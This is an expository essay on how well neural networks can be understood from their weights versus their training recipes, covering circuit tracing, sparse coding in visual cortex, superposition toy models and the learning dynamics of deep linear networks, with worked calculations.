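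What the short program lacks is a quick way of finding out what it will produce. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced a term for the extreme case in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than going through all the steps. The one-weight network from the first section is not irreducible. It starts at 1, and each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, so after $n$ steps the weight is

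$$w_n = 3 - 2 \times 0.6^n$$

This formula gives the hundredth weight without calculating the first 99. Nobody has such a formula for the weights of a realistic image recogniser, but that doesn't prove that its training is irreducible. Even an irreducible process can be predictable in outline. For example, people can predict that the water in a heated kettle will boil without calculating the path of every molecule.

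Stein and Raidl argue that training is hard to understand even in outline. They distinguish the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of its learning, and note that learning can be opaque to researchers even when they have all the code, settings and data. These researchers often lack pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the broad consequences of a choice without an exact calculation and to get the behaviour they want. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

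Sensitivity to the starting point is the best known of these. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula from population biology, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. The tenth value is 0.530 if the sequence starts from 0.51, but 0.996 if it starts from 0.52. This sequence has a shortcut, $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$, so a process can be sensitive without being irreducible. For neural networks, Stein and Raidl focus less on the exact starting weights than on how widely a program scatters them. They cite a 2015 study by Kaiming He and colleagues in which a network learned with one spread of starting weights but not with another. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had found that the choice of spread could change the error rate on new examples by up to 12%.

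These cases also show that people can learn something from the recipe. People had chosen starting weights largely by guesswork. Both teams did a short calculation of how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, and used the results to choose better weights.

The second property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on the current values of all the other weights, and each update then changes the gradient. Stein and Raidl think this may be why researchers struggle to find a useful theoretical description of how individual weights in realistic networks change. Researchers instead generalise from experiments, with the usual risks of poorly designed tests and overstated statistics.

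Finally, training is sensitive to its data. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the retrained network reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. However, they searched for an alteration that would do damage, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary small changes.

This makes Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion less attractive. They say that recipes help people make useful interventions and predictions, but people often have to find out by trial what an intervention will do. Their conclusion may still be true, though, because it is comparative. People could predict little from a recipe and still predict more than they could from a list of weights.

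### Why a network is not like a gas

Researchers who describe trained networks directly don't expect to account for every weight. Many hope for a description like the physics of a gas, in which temperature and pressure predict much of the gas's behavior even though nobody can state the position and speed of every molecule.

Lillicrap and Kording considered this analogy for the brain and rejected it because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. They also argued that if the brain's environment is too complicated to communicate, no model compact enough to communicate could do what a brain does.

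Cells aren't interchangeable the way identical atoms are, and neither are the weights of an artificial network. Shuffling AlexNet's weights at random would ruin it, whereas swapping two identical atoms in a gas changes nothing. But the argument about what a compact model could do depends on the assumption that a description of a network should be able to replace the network. A page of text about an image recogniser can't label photographs, but people might be able to use it to predict which photographs the recogniser will get wrong. Lillicrap and Kording accept a version of this point, since they grant that a lossy model of human eye movements could be useful for prediction.

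*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a more practical standard, defining understanding of a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. People can meet this standard for some kinds of behaviour and not others, so a partial description can count as partial understanding.

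The gas analogy also appears on the other side of the argument, where Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that resembles statistical physics. Its laws would describe averages over many weights, not individual weights. If the uniqueness of each part ruled out useful averages, that would threaten this project too, and much of the hope of explaining networks by their training recipes.

### How much circuit tracing describes

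The usefulness of a partial description depends on what it leaves out. Researchers have begun to measure this for language models, and one of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a long list of directions that are each meant to be a feature. They train a small network to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from the list, then put the approximations back into the model and check how much worse it predicts text.

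Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 test on OpenAI's GPT-4. With a dictionary of 16 million entries in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. A longer dictionary can reduce the error, but in the extreme case it would have a separate entry for every piece of text and explain nothing.

Circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas example in the first section, links features from different layers into a chain of causes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for a small 18-layer language model by replacing part of each layer with interpretable features. The substitute's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts on which the original was at least 80% confident. The features missed about 11.5% of the activity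 they were meant to reproduce. The figure was 21.7% for the more capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with three times as many features.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up for whatever the features miss, and then draw a graph of what influenced what. They score each graph for completeness, which is roughly the share of influence that comes from features and the prompt, not from error terms. One graph that they offer as representative scored 0.80. On a stricter measure, which gives credit only for paths that avoid error terms all the way from prompt to answer, it scored 0.61. They prune the graphs to make them readable, and the more they cut, the lower the completeness. For one prompt about an acronym, the results were:

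| Nodes kept in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

For this prompt, a short description covers more than half of the computation, but each further gain requires adding more to the description than the last. This is a little like Lillicrap and Kording's account of Go, in which the first few rules help but many others still matter. The scores also overstate how much is explained in one way, because the graphs show what information the model moved from one word to another but not why. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

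A graph can also be simpler than the model it describes. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks what goes with Copenhagen. With one set of tools, they saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. Their preferred method reduced this to a much shorter path, which is easier to read but possibly less accurate. Researchers from several laboratories have since replicated and extended circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

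The results on arithmetic count against the idea that networks are complicated because the world is. Adding two-digit numbers takes only a few lines to explain, as Marr showed with the cash register. Yet Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 prominent features when the 18-layer model did such sums. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features estimated the rough size of the answer while others worked out its last digit, and the model then combined the results. This method was much longer than the task required. But training on a simple task can also produce a network that people can describe. For example, researchers have worked out how one small network does clock-style addition. So people can't predict the length of a network's description from the complexity of its task alone.

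In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model's weights instead of its activations. The model had 67 million parameters, slightly more than AlexNet. They split its weights into about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for any one token. Many parts had a recognisable function. One responded to words like "there" and "it" when a verb such as "is" was likely to follow. The number of parts in use hardly changed when they gave the method eight times as much capacity, which suggests that the count reflects the model and not just the method.

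With every part switched on, the rebuilt model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that their method classified as important for each token, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%. Those low figures exaggerate the damage, because models improve quickly early in training and slowly later. On the usual measure of prediction error, the original scored 2.71 and the reduced versions scored between 2.94 and 3.02. Still, the removed parts together mattered to the model's predictions.

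None of these researchers has a complete and compact description of a language model, so Lillicrap and Kording's claim that trained networks are hard to describe this way has held up well. The premise that understanding requires such a description has not held up well, because Lindsey and colleagues could change an answer from Austin to Sacramento with a very incomplete account of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues used the parts they had identified to rewrite by hand a piece of the model that helps to predict emotions, and got roughly the change they intended. This edit falls far short of writing a network without training, but it is the kind of intervention Lillicrap and Kording expected people to make through the training recipe.

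How compact an explanation must be also depends on who reads it. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that a future AI might understand networks that people can't. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features in circuit-tracing graphs into labelled groups, which people had done slowly by hand. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the language model found the middle step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, 97 times. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and used a language model to pick out the ones a person should look at. This makes much longer descriptions practical to work with, but people still read only a short summary and have to trust that the language model included the right things.

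## Deriving features from an objective: efficient and sparse coding

If Lillicrap and Kording are right that networks are best understood through their training recipe, researchers should be able to predict something a network learns from its recipe. The best-known early attempt, from vision research, starts with an objective that doesn't mention edges and produces edge detectors much like those in the brain.

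### Barlow's redundant messages

Two decades before Marr compared neurons to feathers, the physiologist Horace Barlow wrote in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that a wing would be mystifying to anyone who didn't know that birds flew. He thought physiologists were in that position with sensory relays, the cells that pass messages from the eyes, ears and skin towards the rest of the brain. They knew many facts about the relays but had little idea what the relays were for.

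Barlow considered three answers. Relays might detect a few signals that matter to the animal, such as those from the small moving objects that a frog snaps at. Relays might also be filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust. He spent most time on the third answer, that relays recode messages so that "their redundancy is reduced but comparatively little information is lost."

He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Suppose two nerve fibres each either fire or stay silent at any moment, so together they can carry two bits. If they always do the same thing, and fire half the time, they carry only one bit, so their redundancy is 50%. A relay that passed on the signal from just one of them would lose no information. Images are redundant in a similar way, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness.

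Barlow assumed that fibres are free of noise and admitted that this was too simple. He described his hypotheses as ideas for guiding research, to be judged by whether they made sense of known facts and led to useful experiments. He didn't derive the responses of any particular cell.

### A cost function that produces edge detectors

Researchers most wanted to derive the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A simple cell's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark to which it responds. It covers a small part of the scene, has a preferred orientation, and picks out detail of a certain size.

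In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, derived all three from one cost function. They described a small patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, as a sum of fixed patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that changes from patch to patch. The training procedure looks for patterns and coefficients that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

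The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second penalises using many coefficients at once, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. One choice for $S$ was $\log(1+x^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the values of $S$ sum to $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ for coefficients of 2 and 0, and to $2\log 3 \approx 2.20$ for two coefficients of $\sqrt 2$, although the squared coefficients add up to 4 in both cases. The objective therefore favours sparse codes, in which only a few units are active for each input. Two other choices of $S$ gave similar results.

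Training alternates between two minimisations:

1. For each patch, the program keeps the patterns fixed and adjusts the coefficients until $E$ has almost stopped falling.
2. After every 100 patches, it keeps those coefficients and moves each pattern a little way down the slope of the average $E$.

The second step adds to each pattern part of the reconstruction error that remained while that pattern was in use. The program also has to control the patterns' overall size. Otherwise the patterns could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would reduce the penalty on the coefficients without making the code any sparser.

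Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. The patterns settled after about 400,000 patches, and the vast majority were localised, oriented and tuned to one scale. Their average length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales than the cells did. The average entropy of a coefficient, which measures how many bits it takes to record, had fallen from 4.6 to 4.0, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the images' variance. This fits Barlow's description of a relay that removes redundancy and loses little information.

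Two further experiments show that both the objective and the images mattered. Principal components analysis, a standard method that captures as much variance as possible with patterns at right angles to one another, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble those that any known cell responds to. It produced the same patterns from images whose edges had been scrambled away, because it depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field also ran their own algorithm on artificial images, and it learned whatever they had built the images from, whether isolated pixels or striped gratings. The objective therefore picks out the sparse parts of whatever data it gets, which in photographs of scenery include edges.

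Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters in 1997 with an approach closer to Barlow's. They used independent components analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. If the outputs are independent, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others, so there is no redundancy between them. Principal components analysis meets a weaker requirement, removing only the correlations between pairs of outputs, and it doesn't produce localised edge filters. ICA produces them without a separate penalty on activity.

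### How much redundancy do edge detectors remove?

These results suggest that V1 cells prefer particular orientations because this reduces redundancy. This explanation would be more convincing if the reduction were large. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured the reduction on patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Their baseline was a set of random filters that remove pairwise correlations but have no preferred orientation, and they checked how much more redundancy other filters could remove.

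| Filters | Grey images (bits per component) | Colour images (bits per component) |
|---|---|---|
| Random decorrelating filters | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| Extra from principal components | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Extra from ICA's oriented filters | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The oriented filters contributed only 2.4% of the total reduction for grey images and 3.2% for colour. The advantage stayed at about 3% on larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues found that principal components allowed better reconstruction than ICA from a limited number of bits.

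They also fitted a model with just two parameters, which ignores the filters' shapes and describes only how a patch's overall strength varies. For grey images, its improvement over the random filters' fit was more than three times as large as ICA's. ICA's outputs therefore can't be truly independent, and instead tend to be strong or weak together.

So oriented filters do minimise redundancy among linear filters, but quite different filters leave only a few per cent more, and some other modest pressure on the brain could favour them. That makes redundancy a poor explanation of why V1 cells have orientations, even though it predicts the orientations correctly. The result is weaker evidence against Olshausen and Field's version, in which each pattern's coefficient depends on the other patterns used to represent the patch and isn't a simple linear function of the image. Compression is also an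 odd goal for V1, which has far more cells than the optic nerve has fibres. Olshausen and Field studied codes with more patterns than input dimensions in a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

### Other objectives, similar filters

Other objectives also lead to edge detectors. AlexNet was trained to label photographs, with no penalty on activity and no requirement of independence, and its first layer learned many oriented filters. In *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018) found the same in networks they trained to classify objects, as long as the early layers had many more units than the image had pixels. When they made the early layers very narrow, the filters became concentric, with a centre and a contrasting surround, like those of retinal cells. Both kinds of network had a classification objective,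 so nobody could have predicted which filters would appear from the objective alone.

*Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (2016) studied learning rules that strengthen connections between units that are active together. The shapes of the learned filters depended mainly on the statistics of the input and only slightly on the function used in the rule. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020), three types of network all learned oriented filters from a million image patches, although the sparse-coding network was the most selective for orientation. If such different methods all produce edge detectors, finding edge detectors in V1 is little evidence of which method the brain uses.

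A more demanding test compares the whole spread of filters with recordings from many cells. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (2016) recounts that in 2002 Dario Ringach found important differences between ICA's filters and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaque monkeys. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer responded in 2007 with a sparse-coding network that limits the number of active units rather than their total activity. Its filters covered the range of shapes in the recordings, including round blobs with no clear orientation. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese also matched this range in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011). The units in their network communicate in spikes, as neurons do, and each connection changes using only information available at that connection. This design answered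 the objection that a real cortex could not run the earlier learning rules.

Matching receptive field shapes doesn't guarantee a match on other measures. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) compared several penalties on activity and found that most units were sharply tuned to orientation under every one, whereas macaque cells are spread fairly evenly between sharp and broad tuning.

Sparse coding can also be tested by changing the input. Animals that grow up with abnormal visual experience develop abnormal receptive fields. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three different sparse-coding models on input that imitated six such conditions, and the models reproduced the observed changes in all six. This is better evidence than a match to normal cells, because the theory had to predict how receptive fields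 would change with the input. But all three models did about equally well, so the results don't favor any one of them.

Barlow's broader idea, that a sensory code should suit the statistics of the world, doesn't depend on any of these models. It implies that people should see common orientations more precisely than rare ones. Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in photographs, and *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) found that people judge these orientations more precisely and that activity in V1 and neighbouring areas shows a similar pattern. Researchers have also applied efficient coding beyond vision, including to grid cells, which fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations.

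### Two features in one unit

The sparse dictionaries from the previous section apply essentially Olshausen and Field's method to a language model's activations instead of image patches. The method assumes that the model has more features than dimensions and that few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked when training would produce a network with these properties.

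Their networks compress a list of features into a smaller number of hidden units and are trained to reconstruct the list from them. The output passes through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The objective is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Unlike Olshausen and Field's objective, it has no penalty on activity. The sparsity is in the data, where each feature is usually zero.

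With five features and two hidden units, the network stored more features as the data became sparser. When all the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition.

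The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit, and can be worked out by hand. Each feature is active independently with probability $p$, and an active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. With no bias, the hidden unit computes $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(w_1h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(w_2h)$.

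One option is to store only the first feature, with weights of 1 and 0. The network then always gets $x_1$ right and always outputs zero for $x_2$. The average square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac13$, and the second feature is active with probability $p$, so the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{first only}} = \frac{pI}{3}$$

The other option is to store both in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted negative output and the network gets both features right. Errors occur only when both are active. Suppose that $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. Then $h = 0.5$ and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such numbers is $\tfrac16$, and both are active with probability $p^2$, which gives

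$$L_{\text{sharing}} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}$$

Sharing has the lower loss when

$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first ($I = 0.1$), sharing is better when $p$ is below about 0.18.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss, first feature only | Loss, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |
| 0.10 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 0.50 | 0.0167 | 0.0458 |

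Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, each feature would disturb the other's output even when it was active alone. The loss from sharing would be $p(1+I)/3$, which is always greater than $pI/3$, so sharing would never be the better choice. The explanation in this example therefore combines the objective, which sets $I$, the data, which set $p$, and the architecture, which provides the ReLU and limits the number of units.

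The formula compares only two sets of weights, but training can find others. At the boundary for $I = 0.1$, weights of 1 and −0.9 have a loss about 5% lower than either option. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation by Tom McGrath in which the best weights can point the same way, at about 0.71 each, when both features are important and usually active. With $I = 1$, the loss for these weights is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the loss for opposite directions when $p$ exceeds $4/7$.

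Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and discarded the worst of each ten. The strategy used by the remaining networks changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied, much as their calculations had predicted. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since trained 3,200 toy models and found that they use nearly all of the capacity their hidden units provide. The recipe therefore predicts a good deal about toy models, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

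### Frequency and width in language models

Nobody knows the full list of features in a language model or how often each is active. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) therefore treats each token as a feature, because token frequencies are easy to count.

They first studied a version of the toy model in which some features are much more common than others. They varied one setting of the learning rule, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most common features. When they reversed it, so that each feature's weights were pushed towards a standard size, the same network stored nearly all the features. The objective and the data alone therefore don't determine how much sharing occurs.

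In the crowded case, where many directions are packed into a space with $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. The theory therefore predicts that the error from interference halves each time the network's width doubles, almost regardless of how common the various features are. Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of openly available language models, whose token directions do overlap heavily. The models' loss fell with width as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, compared with the predicted $1/m$.

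That is quite close for a theory that leaves out nearly everything else a language model does. But Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements of overlap come from the final layer, which turns activations into predictions about the next token, not from the intermediate layers. A matching exponent also doesn't prove that interference causes the loss. A direct test would change the amount of interference and check whether the loss changed as the theory predicts.

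### Why the months form a circle

Frequency and sparsity are poor predictors of which features should lie near each other. In the original toy models, overlap between features mostly increased the loss, so the features spread out. In language models, related features often cluster, and the representations of the months lie in order around a circle.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, traced this difference to correlations between features. They trained the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues, but on real text. The features were the 10,000 most common words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the", and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of text. The network arranged the months in a circle. Overlap between neighbouring months is often helpful because January appears more often with February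 and December than with August. Similarly, "December" in a passage helps the network recover "Christmas".

"Beatles" is an extreme example. The network could hardly recover the word when it was the only one in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. The ReLU was still useful because it suppressed "Beatles" in passages about similar subjects that didn't mention the band.

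Frequency affected how the network stored a word. In a network with 800 hidden units, Prieto and colleagues could recover the 522 most frequent words without a ReLU, while another 4,073 needed one. Clusters of related words were clear when the network compressed the words into 200 hidden units, weakened with 800, and came back when they added weight decay. The results show that correlations are enough to produce such shapes, but these networks are much simpler than language models, so the same may not happen there.

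Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, went further and derived the circle mathematically. They began with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based only on which words appear near one another. The relevant statistic for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

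where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two appear together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each appears at all. An earlier result shows that the main directions of the embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of $M$, meaning its strongest independent patterns. For months, $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves that repeat around the calendar. The slowest pair of waves gives month number $j$ the coordinates

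$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

up to a common scale, and these twelve points lie on a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve with ripples. Both shapes matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. The proof applies only to the embeddings. For the language models, the evidence is the close match.

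Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, and the circle remained in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many words that depend on the time of year, because the months' links with those words are enough to put the months in order. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies similar mathematics to nested categories, using the fact that words appear together less often the further apart they are in a tree of meanings.

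These derivations explain more about the arrangement of features than sparsity and frequency do, and they rely mainly on the data. But a task can also produce such shapes, even when the features aren't correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction of one American city from another, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network's activations still contained a map of the United States, which the task required, and the researchers could read off the coordinates of held-out cities from it. To tell whether a shape comes from correlations or from the task, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features occur together in the training data, as the months do and the cities don't.

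## What mathematics can predict from the recipe

Elhage and colleagues compared the loss from storing one feature with the loss from storing two. This showed which weights would be better, but not whether training would reach them. A full prediction also has to cover how long training takes and which solution it reaches when several are equally good. That requires following the weights from their starting values. Nobody can do this by calculation for a large language model, but researchers have done it for some simpler networks.

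### Learning one pattern at a time

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out exactly how a network learns when it has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, so that it computes $y = W_2W_1x$. The extra layer changes how the network learns, but it doesn't let the network represent anything new, because multiplying by two grids of numbers in turn has the same effect as multiplying by one suitable grid.

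They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. Gradient descent then depends on the data only through a table of how strongly each input goes with each output. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent modes. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, with a strength $s$. If the starting weights keep the modes separate, each mode behaves like a tiny network with two weights in a row: $a$ leads from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and $b$ leads from there to the output pattern. The mode's contribution to the loss is

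$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$$

The slope of $E$ is $-b(s-ab)$ as $a$ changes and $-a(s-ab)$ as $b$ changes. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab)$$

Here $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other weight, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product $u = ab$ obeys

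$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Starting from a small value $u_0$, the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

and it reaches half its final value at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

For example, suppose the network should answer (2, 1) to input A and (1, 2) to input B. The table then has two modes. One is what the two answers have in common, with a strength of 3, and the other is the difference between them, with a strength of 1. If both modes start at 0.001, the strong one is half learned at about $1.33\tau$ and the weak one at about $3.45\tau$.

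| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Network's answer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 0.36 | 0.01 | (0.18, 0.17) |
| $2\tau$ | 2.95 | 0.05 | (1.50, 1.45) |
| $3\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.29 | (1.64, 1.36) |
| $4\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.75 | (1.87, 1.13) |
| $5\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.96 | (1.98, 1.02) |

At $2\tau$ the network has learned what A and B share and produces nearly the same output for both. It distinguishes them only later. Each mode stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, so the loss falls in steps.

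This behaviour comes from the second layer. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation for each mode is $\tau\,dw/dt = s - w$. Starting from zero, every mode is half learned at $0.69\tau$, however strong it is. The two networks have the same objective and data, and can represent the same functions. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a way to isolate the influence of depth on learning, and notes that depth favours low-rank solutions, which are built from few modes.

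Saxe and colleagues' derivation required special starting weights, so they also ran simulations without them. They trained networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties arranged in a branching hierarchy, as animals divide into birds and fish and then into species. Networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, and so did networks with a nonlinear function in the hidden layer, though the researchers warned that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that Saxe and others later used deep linear networks to qualitatively reproduce much of how young children's concepts develop, with broad categories coming before narrower ones.

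The same mathematics can help people choose a recipe. Saxe and colleagues calculated that, with the right starting weights, a deep linear network can learn with only a limited delay compared with a shallow one, no matter how many layers it has. Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate signals without stretching them, make this possible, but the usual independent random weights don't, even when carefully scaled.

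### Small starts and large starts

If both modes start at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the half-way times become $2.49\tau$ and $6.91\tau$. If training stopped at $3\tau$, the network would have learned nearly all of the strong mode and almost none of the weak one. The starting scale therefore affects what a network has learned if training ends early. The weighting of the loss also affects this. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified language model trained with squared error, and finds that reweighting the error makes the model learn all its modes at once.

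The starting weights can also matter after the error has reached zero. In the two-weight model, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant throughout training, which makes the final weights easy to find. For a mode of strength 1 with $b$ starting at 0, both weights end at about 1 if $a$ starts at 0.1. If $a$ starts at 10, it ends at 10.0005 and $b$ ends at about 0.1. Both networks give perfect answers, but $a$ determines the activation of the hidden layer, which grows tenfold in the first network and by 0.005% in the second.

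Researchers call training rich when a network's hidden representations change substantially, and lazy when they hardly change even though the output does. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the small network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved and did not gather around those directions.

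Very wide networks can be lazy for a similar reason. With enough units, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output. If engineers divide the last layer's weights by the square root of the width, as used to be standard, training becomes lazy as the width grows towards infinity. If they divide them by the width itself, each weight has to move further, and training stays rich.

Lazy networks are much easier to analyse because their output is almost a straight-line function of the changes in their weights. The mathematics of linear regression therefore applies, and Simon and colleagues report that it accurately predicts error on new examples. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further on a narrower task, is close to lazy. But a theory of lazy networks can't explain how a network came to represent edges or months, because a lazy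 network's representations barely change during training. The theory also often overestimates how much data an ordinary network needs.

### Choosing among equally good solutions

Expressive networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and the learning rule often provides the inductive bias that determines which one training reaches.

A network that predicts $ax_1 + bx_2$, trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5, fits it perfectly whenever $a + 2b = 5$. Starting from zero, gradient descent always moves $b$ twice as far as $a$, because the slope for $b$ is twice as steep, and it ends at $a = 1$, $b = 2$. Of all the perfect solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. From the same start, a learning rule that uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same small amount ends at $a = b = 5/3$. Both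 networks fit the training example, but given the new inputs 1 and 0, the first predicts 1 and the second about 1.67. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, also evens out step sizes, though less crudely.

The learning rate also affects which solution training reaches. Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes, and it is 4 for the one-weight network in the first section. Gradient descent overshoots by more and more if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. This limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 but only 3.3 for a rate of 0.6, which is why the weight moved further and further from its target at the higher rate. In a large network the curvature varies from place to place. When each step uses the full dataset, the sharpest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$. Simon and colleagues explain that it then stays near that value because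 the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. A higher learning rate therefore leads to a flatter solution. They cite a 2025 study by their co-author Jeremy Cohen and others, which closely reproduces the whole path of training for several learning rules by treating this effect as a penalty on curvature.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged optimisers (learning rules) too much by their speed. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit test, one after another. They compared three optimisers, starting all three from the same weights for each of ten random seeds. Plain stochastic gradient descent and a version of Adam treat each weight more or less separately, while Shampoo also takes some account of how changing one weight affects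 the slopes of others. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and their representations occupied fewer dimensions.

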